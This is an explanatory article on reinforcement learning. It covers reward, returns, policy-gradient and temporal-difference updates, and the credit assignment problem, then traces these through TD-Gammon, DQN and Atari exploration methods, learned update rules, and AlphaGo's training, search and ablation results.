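# AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold and training by reward: what the landmark results show

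## How a system learns from reward, and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that it gets more reward in future. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), names two features that distinguish it from other machine learning. The learner has to discover by trying which actions bring reward, and the reward may come long after the action that led to it. The idea predates computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine with a similar "pleasure-pain system". Programs that learned from reward later beat the best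 human players of several games, including Go, and researchers have since applied the method to mathematics and to problems in science and engineering.

### The vocabulary, in a game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program playing Black is the *agent*, and everything outside its control (the board, the rules and the opponent) is the *environment*. The position on the board is the *state*, and placing a stone is an *action*. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number. For chess and checkers, Sutton and Barto give the natural rewards as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The same scheme fits Go. One complete game is an *episode*.

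This scheme deliberately gives no reward for capturing stones, because a program rewarded for captures might find a way to capture many stones and still lose the game. The drawback is that the reward is *sparse*, arriving only once, at the end. Designers sometimes add intermediate rewards to guide the learning (*reward shaping*), but this carries some of the risk that Sutton and Barto warn against.

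The agent's task is to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the agent's action at time $t$, the return from that time is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Black makes 100 moves and wins, receiving a reward of +1 for the last move and zero for the others. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is +1 at every move. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return at the opening move is $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 0.00003, and the result would hardly affect how the program learned to open. Discounting is more useful in tasks that never end. Without it, an agent that received +1 at every step would have an infinite return, while with $\gamma = 0.99$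 its return would be 100. A game of Go ends, so the rest of the example keeps $\gamma = 1$.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a modern Go program it is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers (its weights), which takes the position as input and produces a probability for every legal move. A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of a position is twice the probability of winning, minus one, so a position that the agent wins 75% of the time has a value of 0.5. Because value depends on the player's policy, the same position might have a value of 0.8 for a master and −0.2 for a beginner.

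Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because a value is only a prediction of reward. But a player needs values to choose a move. The rules of Go supply the reward directly, while the program has to estimate values from experience and keep revising them. Sutton and Barto write that the central role of value estimation is arguably the most important thing the field learned in six decades.

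### Correct answers and scores

*Supervised learning* instead uses a training set that pairs each input with the correct output. For Go, the inputs could be positions from strong players' games, each paired with the move the player chose. The program computes probabilities for the possible moves in a position, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the recorded move more probable.

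A reinforcement learner chooses its own move instead of copying a recorded one, and perhaps 100 moves later it receives +1 or −1. Sutton and Barto call this kind of feedback evaluative. It depends entirely on the action taken and does not show whether another action would have done better, whereas instructive feedback gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did.

So a learner that only receives scores has to explore. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among ten options with noisy rewards. A program that always took the option with the best average so far found the best option in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the best option gave poor rewards on its first few tries, and the program never went back to it. A program that chose at random one time in ten usually found the best option, although its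 random choices kept it from taking that option more than 91% of the time. Pure supervised learning doesn't require exploration, because the program is given the correct answer whatever it guesses.

Supervised learning is also limited because someone has to supply the correct answers. Sutton and Barto point out that for interactive problems it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of the situations an agent will meet. A Go program trained only on human moves also gets no signal favouring a better move that the human missed.

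People have long confused learning from reward with learning from labelled examples. Around 1960 the neural network pioneers Frank Rosenblatt, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used the language of reward and punishment for systems that learned from labelled examples. The information a system receives determines which method it uses, whatever its designers call it.

### From a score to a better policy

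In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning in Britain, described a matchbox machine that played noughts and crosses. Each possible position had its own box, which held beads of a different colour for each possible move. A bead drawn at random from the box decided the move. The boxes and their beads were the machine's policy, and the operator trained it after each game by adding beads to the boxes used in play as a reward or taking beads out as a punishment.

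Go has far too many positions for boxes, so a network holds the policy and calculus does the work of the beads. The basic method is the *policy-gradient update*, in the form that Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. After the game, the training procedure goes back over the agent's moves and for each one changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

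$S_t$ is the position, $A_t$ is the move the agent played, and $\pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$ is the probability the policy gave to that move. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi$, is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. The sign of the return $G_t$ determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Taking the logarithm divides the update by the move's current probability. Without that division, moves the program already plays often would gain an advantage simply because they are updated more often.

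For example, suppose the policy gives two candidate moves 50% each, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Under the usual formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities (the softmax), a win after playing the first candidate raises that move's probability to about 52.5%, and a loss lowers it to about 47.5%.

In a won game, though, $G_t$ is +1 at every move, so the update makes every move of that game more likely, including any blunders the opponent failed to punish. In a lost game, it makes every move less likely, including any good ones.

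The method still works because, over many games, blunders turn up more often in losses than good moves do. Sutton and Barto show mathematically that the average update points in the direction that improves the expected return. They also note that individual updates can vary widely around that average, so learning can be slow.

A common remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the position's value, from the return. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on which move the agent picked, but it can reduce the scatter considerably. From a position with a value of 0.8, a win then counts as +0.2 and a loss as −1.8, so the program learns much more from an unexpected loss than from an expected win. If the blunder at move 40 came in such a position and the program won anyway, training still makes the blunder more likely, but by less than it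 would without the baseline.

### The credit assignment problem

The *credit assignment problem* is the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later reward. The name goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an early survey of the field. Minsky wrote that a game of chess or checkers has a definite result but a vast number of internal decisions behind it, and asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

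Minsky considered the simplest answer, which is to share the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. He accepted that this can work where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, but thought machines that work this way were correspondingly weak at solving problems. His example of failure was a program by a researcher named Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated instructions at random, ran the result, and after each success made the individual instructions more likely to recur in the same places. The program solved some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed much of the trouble to credit assignment, because instructions work in groups, and a group can deserve credit that no single instruction does.

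Minsky also quoted Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who doubted that a result of only win, lose or draw held enough information for a program to learn anything "over available time scales". Newell concluded that "each play of the game must yield much more information", and proposed to get it by splitting the task into subgoals that the program could score separately. Minsky agreed. Because Newell was referring to the time available, his objection depends on how many games a machine can play, and the number needed to assess a single move is easy to work out.

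Suppose that in some position a program can play move A, after which it wins 50% of its games, or move B, after which it wins 51%. It has nothing to go on except final results. It plays $n$ games with each move and compares the two win rates. Each game is close to a coin toss, so the variance of each measured win rate is about $0.25/n$, and the standard error of the difference between them (the typical size of the error due to luck) is

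$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. The true difference is 0.01, so $2\sqrt{0.5/n}$ must equal 0.01, which gives $n = 20{,}000$. Comparing two moves in one position therefore takes 20,000 games with each move, or 40,000 in all. Even then, the measured difference will reach two standard errors only about half the time, because the true difference is exactly two standard errors. After 200 games with each move, the standard error is five percentage points, and the better move will look worse in roughly two comparisons out of five. Large improvements take far fewer games to detect. If B won 60% of its games, about 200 games with each move would be enough.

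The same arithmetic applies to the policy-gradient update. In the earlier example with two equally likely moves, each result shifted the policy by about 2.5 percentage points one way or the other. If one move wins 51% of games and the other 50%, the average shift towards the better move is 0.025 points per game, a hundredth of the shift from a single result.

The figure of 20,000 does not have to be multiplied by the number of moves in a game, because each game provides evidence about every decision in it. In other respects the figure is too optimistic. Few positions after the opening recur, so the network has to apply what it learned in one position to similar ones. The policy also changes during training, which changes the winning chances that the program is trying to measure.

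Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Delay makes this difficult, as does the fact that some actions have no influence. When a game of Go is already securely won, for example, almost any move precedes a win. Feedback is also noisy, which makes it hard to tell lucky outcomes from earned ones. Pignatelli and colleagues add that the mathematical nature of credit is still poorly understood, some sixty years after Minsky raised the question. They distinguish this problem, which concerns decisions spread over time, from the problems of assigning credit to weights inside a network and to members of a team, which share its name.

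A good value function would make most of those 40,000 games unnecessary. If the program had accurate values for the positions that moves A and B lead to, it could compare 0.00 with 0.02 and choose at once. The hard part is then learning those values, which the program can do by updating each estimate towards a later one (*bootstrapping*), looking ahead through possible continuations, or playing an enormous number of games.

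The landmark systems combined these remedies in different proportions. Programs for backgammon and Atari video games came first, followed by AlphaGo, which started from human games, and its successors AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, which did not use human games. Other systems played StarCraft II and Dota 2, which are longer games in which much of the state is hidden. Outside games, researchers have used reward to train systems that search for faster ways to multiply matrices and sort lists, control the plasma in a fusion device, and do mathematics, where an automatic check can replace the result of a game. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often appears on the same list, but it learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. Its training therefore supplied correct answers, whereas AlphaGo's self-play supplied only wins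 and losses.

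## Backgammon and Atari: learning from scores before AlphaGo

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. The program scored each position as a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. In an early form of bootstrapping, it adjusted the weights to move each position's score closer to the score it found by looking further ahead. But Samuel gave the program no reward for winning, so nothing tied its scores to the results of games, and it sometimes played worse after more practice.

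Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used the final result of each game in training TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions around a board. A checker standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, put the number of possible positions at more than $10^{20}$. With 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, there are several hundred continuations at every turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. This made deep search impractical, so the program needed a good value function.

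TD-Gammon's value function was a small neural network. In the first experiments, its input was just the number of checkers of each colour at each location. Its four outputs estimated each side's chances of a normal win and of a *gammon*, which counts double because the loser has not taken any checkers off the board. The program had no separate policy network, so it chose a move by scoring every position it could legally reach and taking the best. In training, it played both sides of every game, starting from random weights.

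### Bootstrapping through four positions

Suppose a game passes through positions A, B, C and D, after which Black wins and receives +1. Every value starts at 0, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). After each move the program updates the value of the position it has just left:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

The part in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and one made a step later. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, each update closes half the gap. If the same game occurs four times, the values change as follows.

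| After game | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

In the first game, only D's value changes, because A, B and C each lead to a position whose value is still 0. In the second game, C's value moves towards D's new value. The win doesn't affect A's value until the fourth game.

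It would be quicker here to move all four values towards +1 as soon as the game ended, but bootstrapping helps when luck affects the result. Suppose C has an accurate value of 0.8, built up over thousands of games, and a new position E leads to C in a game that Black then loses through bad dice. A program that learns only from final results would lower its estimate of E towards −1, while a bootstrapping program would raise it towards 0.8, which is much nearer the truth. But if the value of C is wrong, the error carries over to the estimate of E.

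Tesauro used a method called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton had developed and which combines the two approaches. It changes the network's weights $w$ after each move by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

where $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at time $t$. After the last position, the actual result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$. The sum sends each error back to earlier positions, shrinking it by a factor of $\lambda$ per step. At $\lambda = 0$ only the latest estimate changes, as in the table, and at $\lambda = 1$ the error reaches the opening at full strength. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the first game in the example would already give D, C, B and A values of 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and about 0.36.

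### TD-Gammon against experts

A network with 40 hidden units and only the raw board as input played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, after 200,000 games of self-play. Neurogammon had been trained by supervised learning on recorded expert games, with extra inputs that Tesauro designed to encode expert concepts. It had won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Self-play had therefore matched training on expert games, without any built-in knowledge of good play. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the temporal-difference update, because the two programs also learned from different games.

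Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs to the self-taught network to make TD-Gammon 1.0, so the versions that played experts contained human knowledge. They also used a formula from the 1970s to decide when to double the stakes, and from version 2.0 they searched two moves ahead. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, according to *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a short online history.

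TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These samples are small for a game with dice. If one game's result typically varies by two points around the average, the standard error over 40 games is $2/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.32 points per game. Version 1.0 lost only about 0.25 points per game, so the match scores alone cannot show that the later versions were better.

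Expert analysis is stronger evidence. Kit Woolsey, then one of the highest-rated players in the world, studied dozens of the program's games and concluded that it evaluated positions far better than he did, though he found technical weaknesses. TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. TD-Gammon instead split the two checkers at the back. When it played out both choices thousands of times with random dice, the split did better. That test relied on the program's own play, but a few top players then tried the split in tournaments and did well. By 1995 almost everyone had adopted it.

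Tesauro thought the dice explained part of this success. The program always played the move it rated highest, and in many learning problems a program that does this never discovers better moves. In backgammon, the dice kept leading it to new positions. They also helped ensure every game ended. Early games between random networks could last thousands of moves, against 50 or 60 in human play. But checkers move backwards only when hit, so someone eventually won and the program received its reward. Chance also smooths the value function, so a small change in the position usually makes a small change in the probability of winning. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder for these reasons, and suggested adding randomness artificially.

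The network's generalisation also helped it choose moves. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is too large an error to separate good moves from excellent ones. But the positions a player chooses between on a given turn are similar, so the network made nearly the same error on all of them and still ranked them correctly.

### Atari games from the screen

Backgammon's board is compact enough that Tesauro could describe it to the network in a few numbers. Many researchers doubted that the approach would work far beyond this game. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), the prevailing view before 2013 was that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games. In 2013 the London company DeepMind presented the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which learned to play seven Atari 2600 video games from screen images. A 2015 paper in *Nature* extended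 the test to 49 games.

DQN took the last four screen images as input and produced one number for each joystick action. That number, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The reward was based on the change in the game's score, with any gain counted as +1 and any loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit every game. DeepMind used one network design for all 49 games but trained a fresh copy on each, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

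The training procedure moved each estimate towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and the maximum is the network's highest estimate for any action available there. With a reward of 0, a best next estimate of 5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the target is 4.95, so training would raise a current estimate of 4. This is the same bootstrapping as in the four-position chain, except that the target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually did. The system can therefore learn from experience collected under an earlier policy.

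DQN relied on this for its *replay memory*, which held the last million steps of play. Successive screens are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order would keep adapting to whatever was happening just then. DQN instead trained on random samples from the memory, which also let it use each experience several times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* calls replay critical because performance deteriorated severely without it.

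The symbol $\theta^-$ refers to the weights of a *target network*, a copy of the main network that the system refreshed only every 10,000 updates. Successive screens look so alike that an update that raises the estimate for one tends to raise the estimate for the other. If the main network also set the targets, each correction would shift its own target, and the estimates could diverge. Holding the copy fixed keeps the targets stable between refreshes.

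On the 49 games, DQN scored higher than the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 and reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. The percentages come from the formula

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

so random play counts as 0 and the tester as 100. Results varied enormously between games. In a later set of runs, which *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists, DQN averaged 92 points in Breakout, against 30 for the human reference and 2 for random play, which works out at about 320%. In Centipede it scored 2,378, barely above random play at 2,091 and far below the human 12,017, or about 3%. These runs used a harder setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action, so a program cannot simply memorise a sequence of moves.

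### Finding a reward and crediting it

In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored about zero. The player controls an explorer in an underground temple and scores nothing until the explorer has climbed down ladders, crossed the first room, avoided a skull and picked up a key. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that this takes about 70 decisions, each among 18 joystick actions. Many sequences would work, but even if half the actions were acceptable at every step, random play would succeed only once in about $10^{21}$ attempts. A standard training run of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions.

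DQN explored by occasionally choosing a random action, which is little better than random play when every estimate is the same. Until it gets the key, every reward is 0 and every target is close to $0 + 0.99 \times 0$, so the update rule works as intended but has no reward to pass back. Better credit assignment alone would not fix this failure of exploration.

Skiing has the opposite difficulty. The player steers down a slope through a series of gates, and the penalties for missed gates all arrive at the end of the run. The program receives them without any special effort, but has to work out which turns, hundreds of decisions earlier, caused them. Some games have both problems. Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching an important item in Private Eye, a detective game, takes about 600 correct decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward keeps about half its value at the first decision if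 it is 70 steps away, but only 0.24% if it is 600 steps away. Even after finding the item, a program would have very little signal for improving its first moves.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, dealt with exploration directly. It kept an archive of situations it had reached, each identified by a coarse, shrunken version of the screen. It repeatedly picked one, restored the emulator to that point and tried random actions from there, so it could attempt the 51st correct decision without repeating the first 50 by luck. Since an ordinary player cannot restore saved states, a second phase trained a network to reproduce the best runs, starting near the end of each run and gradually moving the starting point back. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The first phase needed no neural network, which is good evidence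 that finding the reward had been the main obstacle in this game.

DeepMind (2020) reported that its earlier systems and their relatives had consistently failed on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. Its new system, Agent57, was the first to beat the human reference on all 57 games of the standard set. To encourage exploration, Agent57 gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It also trained a family of policies that differed in how much they explored and in the length of their horizons, and learned which to use at each stage of training. The longer horizons were meant to help it credit early actions for later rewards. Average scores had hidden the earlier failures. MuZero, a later relative of AlphaGo, had very high typical scores on Atari but fell far below the human level on its worst games. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human reference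 on every game, about 400 times the usual 200 million.

The problem remains unsolved when training is limited to 200 million frames. Lintunen and Machado's program, Wayfarer, learns short skills, such as moving right and down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill as a single decision. It rewards these skills for moving between parts of the game that are hard to travel between, so it can learn them before scoring any points. Its median score on Montezuma's Revenge over five runs was 5,108, compared with 4,753 for the human reference and 0 for DQN. But it scored −29,730 in Skiing, well below random play at −17,098, and never scored above zero in Pitfall.

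Choosing a skill as one decision could also help with assigning credit, since fewer decisions then separate an action from its reward. To test this, Lintunen and Machado trained a version that used the skills only to explore. It was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. But that version also chose its exploratory actions differently, and when both versions used the same method, learning values for the skills helped only slightly. The evidence that the skills help with exploration is much stronger than the evidence that they help with credit.

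### Learning rules discovered by machine

People designed the update rules in all these systems. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a method that learns the rule itself. Each agent has a policy and also produces several predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. A second network, the *meta-network*, takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent then changes its weights to move its outputs towards those targets. In DQN, the formula for $y$ supplied the targets.

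The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. Oh and colleagues trained a large population of agents with it, measured their performance, and adjusted the meta-network in the direction that would have improved it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had presented an earlier version, which found its own form of bootstrapping in toy problems and transferred to Atari with moderate success. The 2025 version learned from the Atari games themselves.

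A reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives the resulting rule, Disco57, a score of 13.86 on the 57 Atari games, higher than any published rule designed by people. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference. The score is an *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the results. It leaves out the worst quarter, so it could be just as high if the agents scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers discovered the rule on these same games, so its results elsewhere are a better test of whether it is generally useful. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, discovered on 103 environments, did about as well on Atari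 and better on the other benchmarks. In both cases people still designed the agents' networks and the general form of the update.

Discovering the rules took a lot of computation. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026), an independent researcher, cites 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores running for 60 hours for Disco103, and about 34 billion steps of play for Disco57 to reach its best rule. Gaspard also ran the released Disco103 rule on six familiar tasks, using small networks and 4 million decisions per agent. It beat DQN's average score on two of them, Qbert (874 points to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389), though the Seaquest difference was smaller than the spread between runs. In Breakout it averaged 1.6 points to DQN's 9.2. In the four Atari games tested, the agents received the console's memory contents instead of screen images, and they were much smaller than the agents used for discovery,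 so the results do not contradict the Atari scores in *Nature*. They do suggest that the rule's advantage depends on the scale and type of agent.

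## AlphaGo: human games, self-play and search

Tesauro expected Go to be harder than backgammon for a program that learns from self-play, and for two decades it was. IBM's Deep Blue used a different method to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a hand-written formula. In 2015 the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs. That October DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional 5–0, and the following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo learned partly from human games and partly from reward, and it searched ahead before every move, so the victories alone do not show how much reward contributed.

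### Why Go resisted search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. This makes roughly $35^{80} \approx 10^{123}$ possible games of chess and $250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$ of Go.

No computer can search either chess or Go to the end. Chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position they reach. Counting the pieces gives a useful score in chess, but in Go every stone is worth the same. Whether a group of stones will survive can also depend on a fight dozens of moves later, and nobody had found a formula for scoring such positions well.

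From about 2006, Go programs replaced the formula with *playouts*. The program finished the game many times from the same position with quick, partly random moves, and counted how often each side won. Playouts combined with a search tree brought the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen to 6 dan, a high amateur grade, on the Go server KGS. AlphaGo kept the tree and the playouts, and added a policy network to narrow the choice of moves and a value network to judge positions directly.

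### Learning from human moves

DeepMind first trained a policy network by supervised learning on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS. The input included some hand-designed features, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones. On positions kept out of training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. With only the board and the recent moves as input, it reached 55.7%, so the extra features added little accuracy.

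In matches, AlphaGo used a faster network that scored 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds per position. The 57.0% network took about 55 milliseconds because it averaged its answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board. When the two networks chose moves directly, the more accurate one won 69% of the games. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, presumably because the search had time to examine far fewer positions.

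DeepMind also used human games to train a much simpler policy for playouts, based on small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but was more than a thousand times faster than the main policy network.

### Learning from wins and losses

A second copy of the policy network then learned from reward. It started with the imitating network's weights and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt to a single opponent. It was trained with REINFORCE, and its only reward was the result of the game. The network played 1.28 million games in one day, in 10,000 batches of 128. Subtracting the value network's prediction from the reward as a baseline improved the network only slightly further.

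The refined network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating one. The refined network, which did no search, also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier supervised networks had won 11% against Pachi, but much of the improvement came from better imitation. DeepMind's imitating network, also without search, won 55% against Pachi when Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move.

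The value network learned to predict the winner of a game from a board position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

To fix this, DeepMind generated 30 million games and took one position from each. The imitating policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the next move was chosen at random, and the refined policy then played both sides to the end. The position after the random move went into the training set, labelled with the game's winner. With this training set, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

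This last stage was supervised learning in form, but its labels were rewards from self-play. Unlike TD-Gammon, the network did not bootstrap, which means learning from its own later estimates. It learned from the final results of games, and it could average out the luck in single results over millions of similar positions. Its evaluations were nearly as accurate as playouts by the refined policy and took 15,000 times less computation.

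### The four steps of tree search

Before each move, AlphaGo combined these parts using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which ran many simulations from the current position. For every move in its tree, the program stored a prior probability $P$ from the policy network, the number $N$ of simulations that had passed through the move, and the average evaluation $Q$, between −1 and +1, of the positions those simulations reached.

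The first step is *selection*. The simulation moves down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $c$ controls how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that favours moves with a high prior and few visits. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 60 visits and an average of 0.1. Move B has a prior of 0.05, four visits and an average of 0.2. With $c = 5$, DeepMind's setting for its first match, the bonuses are about 0.41 and 0.5. B's total is 0.70 against A's 0.51, so the next simulation follows B even though its prior is ten times lower.

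A very low prior can keep a move out of the search for a long time. If a move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and no visits, its bonus is only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and reaches 0.5 after a million.

*Expansion* adds a position to the tree once enough simulations have reached it (initially 40), and the policy network supplies priors for its moves. *Evaluation* scores the position at the end of the simulation. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout, so an estimate of 0.2 and a won playout gave 0.6. *Backup* then updates each move along the path, adding one to its visit count and including the new score in its average. If the simulation through B scored 0.6, B's average would rise from 0.2 to 0.28.

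When its time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average evaluation, because a few lucky evaluations can inflate the average of a rarely visited move.

### How much did reward contribute?

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and measured each version's playing strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Every version ran on one machine with five seconds per move.

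| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No (and no search) | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Where the policy network is missing, a simpler pattern-based policy supplied the priors.

The policy network in this table is the one that imitates human moves. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with it than with the refined network, although the refined network won most of their direct games. They suggest that human players choose a varied range of promising moves, while training by reward concentrates on the single best move. This helps a network that must choose a move by itself. A search can correct a bad suggestion by looking further, but it may never examine a good move with a prior close to zero.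 This explanation is a conjecture, and the paper gives no win rate to show the size of the advantage.

The refined policy therefore contributed only by playing the games from which the value network learned. It never chose a move in a match or guided the search. The second row of the table, with no value network, shows AlphaGo without anything trained by reward. Using only imitation of human moves, playouts and search, this version was rated 2,416, almost 500 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the test, at 1,929.

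Adding the value network brought another 474 points, and the full version won 95% of its games against the one without it. DeepMind also tried a value network trained on games played by the imitating policy. It did worse in the search than the one based on the refined policy, but it could presumably have supplied part of the 474 points, so the gain can't all be credited to policy-gradient training.

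The gain also depends on the rest of the program. When the simpler policy supplied the priors, adding the value network to playouts raised the program's rating by 620 points. None of these versions shows what reward could do alone, because the playouts, the priors and the value network's training games all depended on human moves. DeepMind later tested that with AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

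### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave one of them, Crazy Stone, four free moves at the start, it still won 77% of the games. For AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, DeepMind spread the search over 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. This larger version won 77% of its games against the single-machine one.

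AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan also played five informal games against it with much less thinking time and won two. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

The version that played Lee Sedol in Seoul five months later had the same basic design. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* calls the two versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee and gives them Elo ratings of 3,144 and 3,739. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and faster hardware. DeepMind also trained its value network on quick self-play games by the full system, including the search, instead of games by the policy network alone, and repeated this process several times. Reward from self-play may therefore have contributed more to AlphaGo Lee than to AlphaGo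 Fan, but the ratings do not separate its effect from those of the other changes.

Lee, who had won 18 world titles, lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, described in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) how the fifth game was close until the very end. The 4–1 score is limited evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, since a player evenly matched with the opponent would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, which removed most of the doubt about whether such a program could outplay the best humans.

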